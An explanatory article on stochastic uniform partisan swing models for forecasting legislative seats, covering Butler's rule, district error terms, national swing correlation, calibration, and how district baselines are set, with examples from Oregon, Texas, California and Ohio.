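# Stochastic uniform partisan swing models: forecasting legislative seats and calibrating the odds

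## From votes to seats: uniform swing and why it needs an error term

A stochastic uniform partisan swing model forecasts legislative elections. It starts from each district's usual level of party support, moves all districts together by a national swing, and adds a separate random error to each district. A computer repeats the last two steps thousands of times, and the forecaster counts how often a party carries a given district or wins a majority. Political scientists also use such models to judge whether a map of districts favors one party. The model grew out of uniform swing, an older, simpler rule that has no random part but still predicts seat totals surprisingly well.

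### Votes, districts and swing

In a legislature of single-member districts, the candidate with the most votes in each district wins its seat. A party gains no seats from votes in districts it loses or from votes beyond what it needs in districts it wins. Its seat total therefore depends on how its votes are distributed across districts as well as on how many it has. *The Essential Role of Statistical Inference in Evaluating Electoral Systems* (Katz, King and Rosenblatt, 2021) compares two ways of drawing four districts in a state where the Democrats average about 25% of the vote. Under the first plan, their district shares are 10%, 15%, 20% and 55%, and they win one seat. Under the second, their shares are 5%, 26%, 34% and 35%, and they win none. If every share rises by 25 points, so that the parties tie on average, the first plan still gives the Democrats one seat, but the second gives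 them three.

Forecasters usually reduce the result in each district i to a two-party vote share, y_i, which is one major party's votes divided by the votes of both major parties. If no other candidate can win, the party wins the district when y_i is above one half. This works better in the United States than in most places. Linzer (2012) notes that fewer than a third of the countries with single-member districts have true two-party systems. Where a third party can win seats, y_i alone does not determine the winner.

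Swing is the change in a party's average district vote share from one election to the next, so a rise from 48% to 51% is a swing of three points. A forecaster also has to know how that change is spread across districts. Under uniform swing, every district moves by the same number of points, while under proportional swing the movement depends on how strong the party already was in the district. Wilson and Grofman (2022) write in *Models of inter-election change in partisan vote share* that researchers have left the choice between these two main models unresolved for decades.

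### Butler's rule

Uniform swing goes back to David Butler, who introduced it in 1951 in an appendix to *The British General Election of 1950*. Take a legislature of N districts with shares y_1, ..., y_N at the last election and an average share of ȳ. If the average moves by δ, the rule puts the new share in every district at y_i + δ. The party's predicted share of the seats is then

S(ȳ + δ) = (number of districts with y_i + δ > 1/2) / N

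*Theoretical Foundations and Empirical Evaluations of Partisan Fairness in District-Based Democracies* (Katz, King and Rosenblatt, 2018) gives the rule in essentially this form. Its average weights every district equally, regardless of turnout. This average matches the party's share of all ballots when turnout and party support are uncorrelated across districts.

Varying δ traces out a seats-votes curve, which gives the expected share of seats for each possible average vote. King describes how to draw one in *Representation through Legislative Redistricting* (1989). The analyst plots the real result, then repeatedly adds or subtracts a percentage point in every district, recounts the seats, and plots the new average vote and seat share. Large shifts can push lopsided districts above 100% or below zero. Katz and colleagues cut such shares off at the limits. King instead shifts districts on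 the logit scale, which replaces a vote share y with ln(y/(1−y)). Any shift on that scale still gives a share between 0 and 1, and districts near one half move almost as they would under a uniform shift.

Uniform swing is simple enough to put into law. *Implementing partisan symmetry* (DeFord, Dhamankar and colleagues, 2020) quotes a provision that Missouri's voters added to the state constitution in 2018. The provision called for simulated elections in which the statewide vote shifts by one to five points toward each party and every district shifts by the same amount. Voters rewrote the reform and removed parts of it in 2020.

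### Oregon in 2016

Oregon elected five members of the US House of Representatives in 2016. Counting only the top two candidates in each district, the vote shares on the Republican side were .221, .383, .417, .446 and .719. They average .437, and Republicans won one seat.

The lowest of these figures, .221, is a stand-in for a Republican share. No Republican filed to run in the 3rd district, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon's 3rd Congressional District election, 2016*, so the figure is based on the vote for an independent, David Walker. He won 78,154 votes to 274,687 for the Democrat, Earl Blumenauer, according to the Oregon Secretary of State's *November 8, 2016, General Election Abstract of Votes* (2016). Analysts who use two-party shares have to fill such gaps. This stand-in changes the average slightly, and Republicans would not win the seat under any plausible swing.

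Now suppose the Republicans had tied the Democrats on average. That takes a swing of .500 − .437, or 6.3 points, in every district.

| Share in 2016 | Share after the swing | Average at which the seat changes hands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| .221 | .284 | .716 |
| .383 | .446 | .554 |
| .417 | .480 | .520 |
| .446 | .509 | .491 |
| .719 | .782 | .218 |

Two districts are now above one half, so half the vote gives the Republicans two seats of five.

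The last column is enough to draw the curve, with the average vote on the horizontal axis and seats on the vertical. The curve stays at zero until the average vote reaches 21.8%, then rises to one seat and stays there for 27 points. Between 49.1% and 55.4% it rises by three seats, to four. It reaches five at 71.6%, with the last district. The curve has one step per district, and the steps are close together wherever many districts have similar vote shares.

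The steepness of the staircase is the system's responsiveness, the percentage points of seats a party gains for each extra percentage point of the vote. Responsiveness is zero on a single step, so analysts measure it over a range. When the Oregon Republicans' average vote share rises from 45% to 55%, they go from one seat to three. Their share of seats rises 40 points for a 10-point rise in votes, a responsiveness of 4.

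The five-district example only illustrates the arithmetic. In their 2021 article, Katz and colleagues object to drawing such curves for one state's House delegation, because the legislature is the whole House. A complete chamber can look very different. In appendices they added to the earlier article in 2019, they apply uniform swing to the 1996 Kansas House of Representatives, where the Democrats averaged 44% of the vote and won 39% of the seats. Their estimate of the map's bias implies that the Democrats would have won only about 42% of the seats with half the vote. Six more points of the vote would have raised their seat share by only about three points, because so few districts were within six points of changing hands.

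Responsiveness also varies over time. In *Modelling the determinants of swing ratio and bias in US House elections*, Brady and Grofman applied Butler's method to every House election from 1850 to 1980, moving the vote up to ten points either way from the real result. Responsiveness, which they call the "swing ratio", was 3.2 in 1854 and 1.6 in 1976. Over the whole period, it had a correlation of 0.91 with the proportion of competitive seats. A two-point national swing could therefore shift twice as many seats in one era as in another, so a forecaster has to know the current distribution of districts to predict its effect.

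### A test on 646 elections

Real districts do not all swing by the same amount, and Katz and colleagues (2018) checked how much this matters for seat totals. They started with regular elections to both houses of the American state legislatures from 1968 to 2016. They kept elections in chambers with at least 20 districts, all single-member, where at least half the seats were contested and there had been no redistricting since the previous election. This left 646 elections. For uncontested seats, they set the Democratic vote share at .75 if the Democrat won and .25 if the Republican won, a choice that made no material difference.

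For each election, they added the actual swing to the Democrats' district vote shares from the previous election and calculated the fraction of districts above one half. They then subtracted this prediction from the Democrats' actual share of the seats. The median error was 0.0000 and the mean was −0.001, or −0.1 percentage points. The middle half of the errors (the interquartile range) ran from −0.025 to 0.021.

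A median error of zero means that the rule leans toward neither party, but large misses in opposite directions could produce it as easily as small ones. The interquartile range is a better guide to accuracy, and it is narrow. In a chamber of 100 seats, half of the predictions were within about two and a half seats of the actual result. The other half missed by more, enough to get a close majority wrong.

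Katz and colleagues also plotted the errors against the size of the swing and found no sign that predictions got worse as swings grew. This is the more surprising result, because uniform swing carries forward the previous election's pattern of district results and so might be expected to fail when politics moves a lot. They conclude that the relative positions of districts are stable and that most of the unpredictability comes from the statewide swing.

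In this test, Katz and colleagues computed the statewide swing, δ, from the results of the election they were predicting. This suited their purpose, which was to ask how a given map turns votes into seats. For that question they regard the errors as an upper bound, since candidates and campaigns also changed between the two elections. A forecaster working before election day has to estimate δ, and any error in the estimate is multiplied by responsiveness, which lay between 1 and 3 for most of the 963 state legislative elections they examined. A two-point error in the swing would therefore usually move the seat forecast by two to six points, often more than the typical error in the test.

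### What a rule without error leaves out

The test also used totals, in which errors in individual districts can cancel. King instead plotted the Democratic share in each Pennsylvania State Assembly district in 1974 against its share in 1972, and found points scattered near a straight line. Exact uniform swing would put every point on the line. Other pairs of elections looked similar, though the amount of scatter varied. Brady and Grofman report that in all but one pair of successive House elections between 1850 and 1980, the district shifts had a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution, meaning that most districts moved nearly alike and a few moved very differently.

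Ignoring the scatter can distort the seat count when districts are near 50%. Uniform swing counts a district at 50.1% as a full seat and one at 49.9% as nothing, though nobody could tell the two apart in advance. If it places ten districts at 50.1%, it awards the party all ten. But if each district can stray by several points in either direction, the party should expect to win about five.

The rule's other weakness is that it attaches no probability to its total. King objected that it assumes away the variability and so makes every standard error zero. Suppose, for illustration, that each district in the Oregon example departs from the common swing by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of five points. With the statewide average at 50%, the district that the rule puts at 50.9% then goes Republican 57% of the time, the one at 48.0% does so 34% of the time,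 and the one at 44.6% does so 14% of the time. The expected number of Republican seats is 2.05, close to the rule's total of two, but the Republicans win exactly two seats in only 49% of cases. They win one seat in 24%, three in 24%, and four in the remaining 3%.

An error term can thus barely change the average forecast and still change what we should conclude from it. This distinction helps explain a dispute over gerrymandering, the drawing of district lines to win extra seats. DeFord and colleagues criticize measures of partisan fairness that rest on uniform swing, and argue that adding random noise with a mean of zero would make their findings less precise without altering the basic structure. Katz and colleagues answer in the 2021 article that, in legislatures with few districts, the patterns in question will almost always disappear within properly calculated confidence intervals. The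 Oregon arithmetic partly supports both sides, because the noise barely moves the expected seat count but leaves the actual count very uncertain. Calculating odds requires measuring that uncertainty, which the stochastic model does by giving each district its own random error and, in a forecast, making the national swing random too.

### Calibration and coverage

A model's odds need to be tested, but a single result is rarely enough to show whether they were good. If a forecaster gives a party a 30% chance of winning a district and the party wins, the forecast may still have been right.

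A model is well calibrated if events happen about as often as its probabilities imply. For example, if a model gives a party a 30% chance in each of 100 districts and the party wins about 30 of them, the model is well calibrated at that level. If the party wins 45, the stated chances were too low. Districts in the same election share a national swing, so 100 districts from one year are a weaker test than 100 spread over many years. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a country where each party wins half the districts, a forecaster who says 50% everywhere is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which districts a party is more likely to win.

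Coverage applies the same idea to ranges. A model might give each of the 435 House districts an interval that should contain the party's vote share with 90% probability. About 392 of the results should then fall inside their intervals. If only 340 do, coverage is 78% instead of 90%, and the intervals are too narrow. Exact uniform swing does badly on both measures because it treats every district's result as certain. Every outcome it calls wrong had been given zero probability, and its intervals have zero width.

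Adding an error term does not guarantee accurate odds, because the error can have the wrong size or shape. Ebanks, Katz and King (2023), in *If a Statistical Model Predicts That Common Events Should Occur Only Once*, find that existing models of congressional elections can be badly overconfident. Events that should occur once in 10,000 elections under those models occur almost every year.

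## Writing the model: baseline, national swing and district error

Political scientists first gave each district a random error around 1990. They were studying redistricting, so they had little need for a random national swing.

### A random error in each district

King took a first step in his 1989 article by letting the swing differ from district to district. (He remarked that Butler's rule should be called constant partisan swing.) In his model, a district's swing is equally likely to take any value within a band around the statewide average. He showed that a wider band makes the legislature less responsive to votes, because more scattered swings leave fewer districts near 50%. He also tried a normal distribution, which made the algebra intractable, but numerical calculations gave similar results.

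In 1990, Gelman and King, in *Estimating the Electoral Consequences of Legislative Redistricting*, wrote down the form that later models share. They studied elections to the lower houses of Ohio, Connecticut and Wisconsin from 1968 to 1980. For district i in election t, their model is

logit(y_it) = α_i + β_t + ε_it, with ε_it ~ N(0, σ_ε²)

The left side is the vote share on the logit scale. The baseline α_i is specific to each district and stays the same from one election to the next. The swing β_t, which is statewide in this application, is the same for every district. The error ε_it is specific to one district in one election, and the sign ~ means it follows the distribution on the right, here a normal with mean zero and variance σ_ε². Since the logit of one half is zero, the party wins the district whenever the three terms add up to more than zero.

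Gelman and King put σ_ε at about 0.2 logits in each of the three states, or roughly five percentage points in a close district. Setting it to zero gives uniform swing on the logit scale, and the analyst can then take each district's baseline directly from its last result. If σ_ε is positive, the analyst has to estimate how much of that result was due to chance.

The errors in this model are independent across districts. Gelman and King conceded that information about individual districts, or about which districts are close together, would probably make the estimates more accurate, but nobody had collected it for these legislatures.

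Their 1994 method, which they built into a program called JudgeIt, made room for such information, and it became the standard in the field. *How American Politics Ensures Electoral Accountability in Congress* (2024) restates the model behind it, which works with vote shares instead of logits:

y_it = X_it θ_t + γ_i + ε_it, with γ_i ~ N(0, σ_γ²) and ε_it ~ N(0, σ_ε²)

X_it is a list of facts about the district, called covariates, and θ_t holds their coefficients, or weights. The usual covariates are the party's share at the last election, which party won then, whether an incumbent is running, whether both parties have a candidate, and whether the district is in the former Confederacy. The term γ_i is a district effect, the lasting difference between a district's results and what its covariates predict. In this model, X_it θ_t + γ_i serves as the baseline.

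Uniform swing is a special case of the model in which the coefficient on the previous share is 1, no other district variables are included, and the same constant is added in every district. The estimated coefficient is usually between 0.6 and 0.8. If two districts differ by ten points at one election and have the same values for the other covariates, the model therefore predicts a gap of only six to eight points at the next, apart from any lasting district effects.

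The 1994 equation has no random term for the national swing. An analyst adds the same chosen shift to every district to see what a different statewide vote would do.

### Choosing the swing or drawing it at random

A chosen swing is appropriate for studying redistricting because someone judging a map wants to know how many seats a party would win with 48% or 52% of the vote, regardless of how likely those shares are. The analyst sets β_t to a series of values and traces out the seats-votes curve.

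In *Widespread Partisan Gerrymandering Mostly Cancels Nationally, but Reduces Electoral Competition*, Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023) used this procedure to compare the US House map drawn after the 2020 census with 5,000 computer-drawn alternatives for each state. When the national vote is between 45% and 55%, an extra percentage point of the vote brings a party 7.8 more seats on average under the real map and 9.2 under the alternatives. They applied the same range of swings to every map, so the difference between the two figures comes from the maps. Random swings would have made the seat total under each map far more uncertain, for reasons unrelated to the district lines.

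A forecaster is in a different position, because plugging in a best guess for β_t gives odds that hold only if the guess is right. For predictions about future elections, Kenny and colleagues therefore draw both the swing and the district errors at random:

logit(y_it) = α_i + β_t + ε_it

β_t ~ N(0, σ_β²)

ε_it ~ t_ν(0, σ_ε²)

They describe this as Gelman and King's 1994 model moved to the logit scale. Its first line is also the 1990 equation. What has changed since 1990 is that β_t now has a distribution, and that ε_it follows a Student t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, which makes large surprises more likely than a normal would. (In the t distribution σ_ε sets the scale of the errors and is smaller than their standard deviation.)

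The zero in the second line means that the expected swing away from the baselines is zero, not that the election is expected to be tied. Kenny and colleagues took their baselines from the presidential elections of 2016 and 2020, so in their forecasts β_t = 0 corresponds to a national Democratic vote of 51.5%. Adding a constant to every α_i and subtracting it from every β_t would leave all the predictions unchanged. Gelman and King resolved this ambiguity in 1990 by setting the swing to zero in whichever election they had observed.

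A mean of zero also suits forecasters who know nothing about the coming campaign. Kenny and colleagues were looking ahead over a decade of elections and had no reason to expect a swing toward either party. A forecaster with good polls a week before the vote would center β_t on the swing in the polls and set σ_β to their typical error, and could leave the rest of the model unchanged.

### Why districts miss together

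A random swing also changes how the districts behave as a group. Take two districts, i and j, in the same election, and treat their baselines as known. Covariance measures how far two quantities tend to be above or below their averages at the same time. Constants do not affect it, so the baselines drop out:

Cov(logit(y_it), logit(y_jt)) = Cov(β_t + ε_it, β_t + ε_jt)

= Var(β_t) + Cov(β_t, ε_jt) + Cov(ε_it, β_t) + Cov(ε_it, ε_jt)

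= σ_β²

The last three terms in the middle line are zero because the swing and the district errors are independent of one another in the model. The covariance is therefore the variance of the swing, which is positive, so the results in any two districts are positively correlated, even if the districts are at opposite ends of the country and have nothing in common politically. Dividing the covariance by the variance of a single district's result gives the correlation, σ_β² / (σ_β² + Var(ε_it)), which is high when national swings are large compared with district errors.

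Even a low correlation between districts matters a great deal for seat totals. Suppose a legislature has 40 districts, all with baselines of 50%. Let the swing have a standard deviation of 0.1 logits, and let the errors be normal with a standard deviation of 0.2 logits. The correlation between any two districts is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04), or 0.2. A party wins both districts in a pair 28% of the time, compared with 25% if the districts were independent.

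The shared swing has only a small effect on each pair of districts, but 40 districts make 780 pairs, so the effects add up. The standard deviation of the party's seat total rises from 3.2 with independent districts to 7.7 with the shared swing. The expected total is 20 seats either way, but winning 28 would be very unusual if the districts were independent, and just an ordinary good year with the shared swing.

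A forecast that treats districts as independent can thus give the right odds in every district and still greatly understate the uncertainty about which party will win a majority. *How American Politics Ensures Electoral Accountability in Congress* makes this a central criticism of the standard model, whose independence assumptions produce confidence intervals that are too narrow. The criticism applies less to a seats-votes curve, because the analyst fixes β_t, which sets its variance to zero, removes the covariance and makes the districts independent under the model.

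### What LogisTiCC adds

Ebanks and colleagues put the covariates of the 1994 model together with a random swing and a t-distributed error. They call the result LogisTiCC, short for "additive logistic t model with contemporaneous correlations", the correlations being those that the shared swing creates. When both parties contest every district, the model is

logit(y_it) = X_it θ_t + γ_i + β_t + ε_it

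θ_tk ~ N(m_k, σ_k²), γ_i ~ N(0, σ_γ²), β_t ~ N(0, σ_β²), ε_it ~ t_ν(0, σ_ε²)

where θ_tk is the coefficient on covariate k in election t, and ν and σ_ε can differ from one election to the next. Kenny and colleagues use a single value of each for all years. Otherwise the last two terms are the same in both models, and the real difference is that LogisTiCC replaces the single number α_i with X_it θ_t + γ_i.

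The distribution for θ_tk reflects how slowly the forces in congressional elections change. The incumbency advantage, for instance, might range between two and ten points over the decades, with only rare sudden jumps. The standard method estimates each year's coefficients from that year alone, which is equivalent to setting σ_k to infinity. Setting σ_k to zero would force the coefficient to be the same in every election. LogisTiCC estimates all the elections between two redistrictings together, with a finite σ_k, so that a poorly measured coefficient in one year moves toward the average of the others. Ebanks and colleagues expect this to help most in small legislatures, where one election supplies little data.

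Fitting several elections at once also lets the modeler use covariates that have the same value everywhere in a given year, such as whether the election is a midterm. With data from a single year, the modeler has no other kind of election for comparison and cannot separate the midterm effect from everything else that happened that year. The 2024 paper, a later version of the work by Ebanks and colleagues, includes a midterm penalty and adds retirements before the election.

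The lasting effect γ_i captures persistent features of a district that standard covariates miss. For example, Minnesota's 7th district favored Donald Trump by about 30 points in 2016 and 2020, yet Collin Peterson, a Democrat who opposed abortion and supported the border wall, held the seat from 1991 to 2021. Because γ_i stays the same until the district's boundaries change, the district's results in two different elections have a covariance of σ_γ² beyond what the covariates explain. The derivation is the same as for β_t, except that the term is shared across years instead of districts.

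Ebanks and colleagues illustrate the national swing with the 1994 election, when the Republicans campaigned on a common program, the Contract With America, which seems to have moved all districts toward the party by about the same amount. Their example of a district error is the 22nd district of Texas in 2006. Tom DeLay, the Republican majority leader, regularly won there by 35 points or more. He resigned under indictment during the campaign, too late for his party to replace him on the ballot, and a Democrat beat the Republican write-in candidate by more than eight points. If district errors were normally distributed, a miss of that size should almost never happen.

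The covariates also affect the covariance between districts. Ebanks and colleagues derive a covariance of σ_β² for given values of the coefficients, but that year's coefficients are also unknown before an election. Averaging over them adds a second term, the sum of x_itk x_jtk σ_k² over all covariates. Incumbency, for example, is coded as 1 for a Democratic incumbent and −1 for a Republican one. If incumbents of both parties are stronger than expected, the Democratic share rises in districts with a Democratic incumbent and falls in those with a Republican one. Results in two districts with Democratic incumbents are therefore more closely correlated than σ_β² alone implies, and results in districts with incumbents of different parties are less closely correlated. Swing in LogisTiCC is strictly uniform only among districts with the same covariates.

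For this flexibility, Ebanks and colleagues estimate 3,567 parameters, and a full analysis with all the tests takes about 48 hours on a 20-core server. Kenny and colleagues need only a baseline for each district and three other numbers, σ_β, σ_ε and ν. Their simpler model also suits their subject, because a district that exists only on a computer-drawn map has no previous House result and no incumbent to enter as covariates. Forecasters of a real election under existing boundaries have that information and good reason to use it.

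### Points, logits and proportions

The 1994 model adds the swing to the vote share, and the other models add it to the logit. The table compares the two methods for a small swing and a large one, with the share and logit swings chosen to have the same effect at a vote share of 50%.

| Starting share | Plus 2.5 points | Plus 0.1 logits | Plus 12.2 points | Plus 0.5 logits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
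| 50% | 52.5% | 52.5% | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| 70% | 72.5% | 72.1% | 82.2% | 79.4% |
| 90% | 92.5% | 90.9% | 102.2% | 93.7% |

A small shift on the logit scale changes a party's vote share, y, by about y(1−y) times the shift. That factor is 0.25 at 50%, 0.21 at 70% and 0.09 at 90%, so a shift of 0.1 logits moves the share by 2.5 points in an even district and by less than one point in a very safe one. Likewise, a district error of 0.2 logits is about five points in a close race but less than two where the party has 90%. Using the logit scale therefore means assuming that vote shares vary less, in percentage points, in lopsided districts than in competitive ones.

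One plausible reason to expect this is that preferences in some precincts are so strong that hardly anyone votes differently when the statewide vote changes, which *On measuring two-party partisan bias in unbalanced states* (2020) considers quite likely. The logit is the logarithm of the ratio of one party's votes to the other's, so a shift of 0.1 in the logit multiplies that ratio by 1.105 in every district.

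In the Oregon example, a swing of 0.28 logits brings the Republicans' average share to one half. The three middle districts move by about seven points and the two lopsided ones by just over five, whereas uniform swing moved all five by 6.3 points. The district that uniform swing put at 50.9% is now at 51.6%, and the Republicans still win two seats. Differences this small help explain why people still use the cruder rule. DeFord and colleagues report that uniform swing in percentage points prevails in practice, and that it appeared in expert testimony as recently as 2019.

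Proportional swing, the other traditional rule, multiplies the party's share by the same factor in every district. If its average falls from 50% to 47.5%, every district share shrinks by a twentieth. The party then loses the most points where it is strongest, the reverse of what the logit implies. In a district where it had 90%, the party loses 0.9 points if the swing is applied on the logit scale, 2.5 under uniform swing and 4.5 under proportional swing. To see which pattern an election followed, an analyst can plot the gap between local and national swing against each district's earlier share. According to *Multi-district preference modelling* (2017), uniform swing should give a horizontal line and proportional swing a sloping one. The English results of 1979 came very close to the uniform pattern, as Lib Dem Voice's *Back to Swing* (2010) found that the Conservatives gained about eight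 points more or less regardless of their earlier strength in a seat.

Proportional swing is inconsistent when there are only two parties, because the result depends on which party's share the analyst multiplies. Suppose a party's average rises from 50% to 52.5%. Multiplying its 70% share in a district by 1.05 gives 73.5%. Its opponent's average has fallen to 47.5%, and multiplying the opponent's 30% share by 0.95 gives 28.5%, which leaves 71.5% for the first party.

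One solution is to always multiply the share of whichever party is losing votes. This keeps every share between 0 and 100%, an advantage over uniform swing that *On measuring two-party partisan bias in unbalanced states* notes for the proportional rule. But the rule is then no longer reversible. If the party's average falls from 50% to 47.5% and returns to 50% at the next election, its share in the 70% district falls to 66.5% and recovers only to 68.1%. Equal shifts in logits give the same answer for both parties, and an equal shift in the opposite direction reverses them exactly.

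Wilson and Grofman take the argument further by starting from axioms, properties that any reasonable model of swing should have. They conclude that both uniform and proportional swing are a bad idea, and they propose a simple alternative that satisfies the axioms. They also show that the flaws have done little damage because all of these rules can be expected to work well when elections are close or swings are small.

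## Setting each district's baseline

Every swing rule starts from a baseline for each district, which the forecaster has to supply. Most baselines come from the district's votes for president, its last vote for the legislature, or a mixture of the two. In US House elections, these sources now produce similar baselines in most districts. Where the baselines differ, the gap can be far larger than any difference between swing rules.

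### Adding up the presidential vote

In a presidential election the same candidates are on the ballot everywhere, so a difference between two districts can't come from who happened to be running there. Kenny and colleagues build their baselines from the 2016 and 2020 presidential results in each precinct, the small area in which officials organize voting. They average the Democratic two-party shares from the two elections. To decide how many votes the precinct should count for, they take the geometric mean of its two turnouts (the square root of their product), because turnout has a skewed distribution. With s_j for the Democratic share in precinct j and n_j for its two-party votes, the baseline number of Democratic votes is

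D_j = ½ (s_j,2016 + s_j,2020) × √(n_j,2016 × n_j,2020)

The remaining votes, R_j, are Republican. They then add up both parties' votes over all the precincts in district i. The logit of the Democratic share is the baseline:

α_i = logit( ΣD_j / (ΣD_j + ΣR_j) )

Suppose a district has two precincts. In one, the Democrats won 40% of 1,000 votes in 2016 and 50% of 1,440 votes in 2020, which gives a baseline of 45% of 1,200 votes, or 540 to 660. In the other, they won 70% of 800 votes and then 66% of 1,250, which gives 68% of 1,000 votes, or 680 to 320. The district total is 1,220 Democratic votes out of 2,200, or 55.5%, and α_i is ln(1,220/980), or 0.22.

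The method needs complete precinct data, so for Kentucky, where some 2020 results were missing, Kenny and colleagues shifted each precinct's 2016 share by its county's swing in logits. Analysts must also choose which elections to use. Jasny, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Gerrymandering and geographic polarization have reduced electoral competition*, use the presidential elections of the five years before a redistricting, which means 2008 alone for the maps of the 2010s. Adding an earlier election reduces the influence of any one election's candidates but brings in older data.

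Presidential baselines leave out everything specific to the House candidates, so a baseline that works well now would have been a poor guide forty years ago. According to *How American Politics Ensures Electoral Accountability in Congress*, the average gap between a party's presidential and House percentages in the same district was about 10 points at its low in the 1950s, reached 15 in the 1980s, and has since fallen to about 2.5.

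### The last legislative vote

A district's last House vote reflects local loyalties that its presidential vote may not. It also reflects one year's luck and one candidate's appeal, so modelers give it a coefficient below 1 and add covariates such as incumbency.

The incumbency advantage is the extra vote share a party can expect from nominating its incumbent instead of the best available newcomer. *How American Politics Ensures Electoral Accountability in Congress* estimates it at about two percentage points in the 1950s, ten in the late 1980s and two again today. If an incumbent wins 58% and then retires, the party would, other things equal, start the next race at about 56% with today's advantage, but at about 48% with the late-1980s advantage.

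Collin Peterson's seat in Minnesota shows the limits of each source. Trump's lead of about 30 points there implies a Democratic baseline near 35%, or −0.62 logits. A forecaster using only the presidential vote would have expected Peterson to lose heavily in 2016 and 2018, but he won both times. LogisTiCC's listed covariates include the last House vote but not the presidential vote, so the model treated his seat as an ordinary Democratic one. That gave the better forecast for as long as he kept running and winning.

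It would have been a bad forecast for anyone else. If Peterson had retired, the incumbency covariate would have lowered his party's forecast by only the average incumbent's advantage, about two points, even though the party's presidential candidates were getting about 35% there. The lasting effect γ_i would not have corrected this, because it belongs to the district and would have remained after he left. It is also small, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.036 logits (less than one point in a close race), presumably because the previous vote already reflects most of what is distinctive about a district. For the 2026 forecast, *ElectIt* (Ebanks, Katz and King) adds effects for candidates who have run for legislative office before, which should let the model remove a candidate's personal following when that candidate leaves.

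### Checking one against the other

Kenny and colleagues compared the two kinds of baseline directly. They fitted their model to House elections since 1976. They had no presidential results by district for the older maps, so they estimated each α_i from the House results, with a separate value for each district in each decade. For the 2010s they also added up their precinct baselines within the old boundaries and plotted the two sets of values against each other.

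They describe the agreement as generally excellent, even though the precinct baselines used only two of the period's three presidential elections. They attribute the few large gaps to unusually strong candidates or regional effects, citing Montana's single district as an example.

This is good evidence for the 2010s, but few voters split their tickets in that decade, which made the test easier to pass. Kenny and colleagues' σ_ε, about 0.18 logits, measures how far House results scatter around baselines fitted to those same results, but they apply it in forecasts to presidential baselines, which have errors of their own. The forecasts should therefore somewhat understate the uncertainty about individual districts, most of all districts like Peterson's.

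### Seats without a contest

If a party fielded no candidate in a district, the last legislative vote there is a poor measure of the party's support. This problem also affects forecasters who use presidential baselines, because they need legislative results to estimate the size of the district error.

One common remedy for uncontested races is to fill in fixed vote shares, such as the 75% and 25% that Katz and colleagues used. This can create apparent shifts in support that never happened. Suppose the Democrats would win 60% in a district at every election if both parties ran, but the Republicans field no candidate in one of them. The recorded Democratic share rises to 75% and then drops back to 60%. Each change is 0.69 logits, almost four times Kenny and colleagues' σ_ε, and enough such seats would make the error distribution look more heavy-tailed than it is. The standard model's covariate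 for unopposed races can remove the average jump but not the variation around it.

Another remedy is to drop these races. Kenny and colleagues keep only races with exactly one candidate from each party, and their 2018 data cover 255 of the 435 districts. Decision Desk HQ, an election-data company, also trained its 2026 model on contested races. Parties tend to stay out of races they expect to lose badly, so the missing districts are not a random sample.

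That choice affects which errors the analyst sees. In a district with a true Democratic baseline of 75%, where errors of +0.3 and −0.3 logits are equally likely, the Democrats would get 80% in good years and 69% in bad ones. If the Republicans can tell which kind of year is coming and run only when the Democrats are weak, every observed result is 69%. The fitted baseline is then six points too low, and the district appears to have no random error. Real parties have only hints about the coming year, so the distortion is milder, but it still pulls the baselines of safe seats toward 50% and usually makes the errors look smaller than they are, whereas fixed values tend to exaggerate them.

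Ebanks and colleagues instead estimate the "effective vote", the share a party would have received in a contested race. They assume that a candidate who ran unopposed would have won anyway. A contested race enters the fit through its exact vote share. A race with an unopposed Democrat enters only through the probability that the Democratic share would have been above one half. In the notation of the simpler model, this is

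Pr(α_i + β_t + ε_it > 0)

The fitting procedure estimates the missing vote share together with everything else, so the uncertainty in that share carries over into the forecast. If the share is also the previous vote in the next election's equation, Ebanks and colleagues predict it from covariates such as the presidential vote and incumbency. Their legislative baseline therefore relies partly on the presidential one in uncontested districts.

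The assumption about unopposed winners is reasonable for most safe seats, but it can fail when a party is missing from the ballot by accident. In 2006, the Republicans had only a write-in candidate in Tom DeLay's old district. If they had fielded no one, the model would have treated the Democrat as certain to win a normal contest there, even though the seat was safely Republican.

### Redrawn districts

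When a state redraws its map, a forecaster can add up the same presidential votes within the new lines. According to Axios' *How Republicans made the House harder for Democrats to win* (2026), Kamala Harris carried 205 House districts in 2024 but would have carried only 200 with the same votes under the new maps.

House votes are harder to reassign to new districts because neighboring precincts may have had different candidates. Ebanks and colleagues suggest subtracting the estimated effects of incumbency and unopposed races from the precinct returns, adding up the results within the new districts, and restoring the incumbency advantage where an incumbent is running. Alternatively, the analyst can use the presidential vote or an average of statewide races. The published tests by Ebanks and colleagues give little guidance on how well any of these methods works, because the tests leave out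 the first election of each redistricting decade. They cover 10,778 of the 14,710 races in the data.

This gap mattered in 2026. States normally redraw their maps after each census, but *ElectIt* counts nine that did so between the 2024 and 2026 elections. In California, voters approved a map drawn by Democrats that made three Republican-held districts solidly Democratic. Roll Call (2025) described Ken Calvert's old 41st District as "unrecognizable", and he chose to run in the neighboring 40th. His 2024 result was a poor baseline for the new 41st, and it came from different voters than those he would face in the 40th. Kevin Kiley, a Republican whose 3rd District had also become solidly Democratic, ran in the 6th as an independent. Ebanks and colleagues had to use their own judgment to classify him, and they counted him as a Republican.

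In Texas, the difficulty was choosing which past election to use. PBS reported that the new map could help Republicans win five more seats. Before the election, the research institute Brookings described an analysis by two political scientists who thought the mapmakers had wrongly assumed that Hispanic voters would vote as they had in 2024. They believed a shift among these voters could cut the gain to two seats. A baseline taken from 2024 alone builds in the same assumption.

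Ohio shows how much the choice of election can matter. In *Quantifying Gerrymandering in Ohio*, Herschlag, Mattingly and Zhou (2026) used precinct votes from 31 statewide contests to total each contest's votes in each of the state's 15 districts. The table gives the number of Democratic seats under the map adopted in 2025.

| Votes used | Democratic share statewide | Democratic seats |
| --- | --- | --- |
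| Governor, 2018 | 47.9% | 3 |
| US Senate, 2026 (estimated) | 52.6% | 8 |
| Governor, 2026 (estimated) | 54.2% | 10 |

In the 2026 House elections, the Democrats won eight seats. The 2018 votes give them five seats under the map used in 2022 and 2024, so with that pattern of votes, the new lines alone would reduce their total by two. The rest of the variation reflects both the geography of the vote and its statewide level. A forecaster who takes a baseline from one of these races has to measure the swing from that race's statewide level, or the forecast will count the same movement twice. Adding up precincts is also imprecise, because their boundaries keep changing and each Ohio county keeps its own map of them.

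### Baselines in the 2026 forecasts

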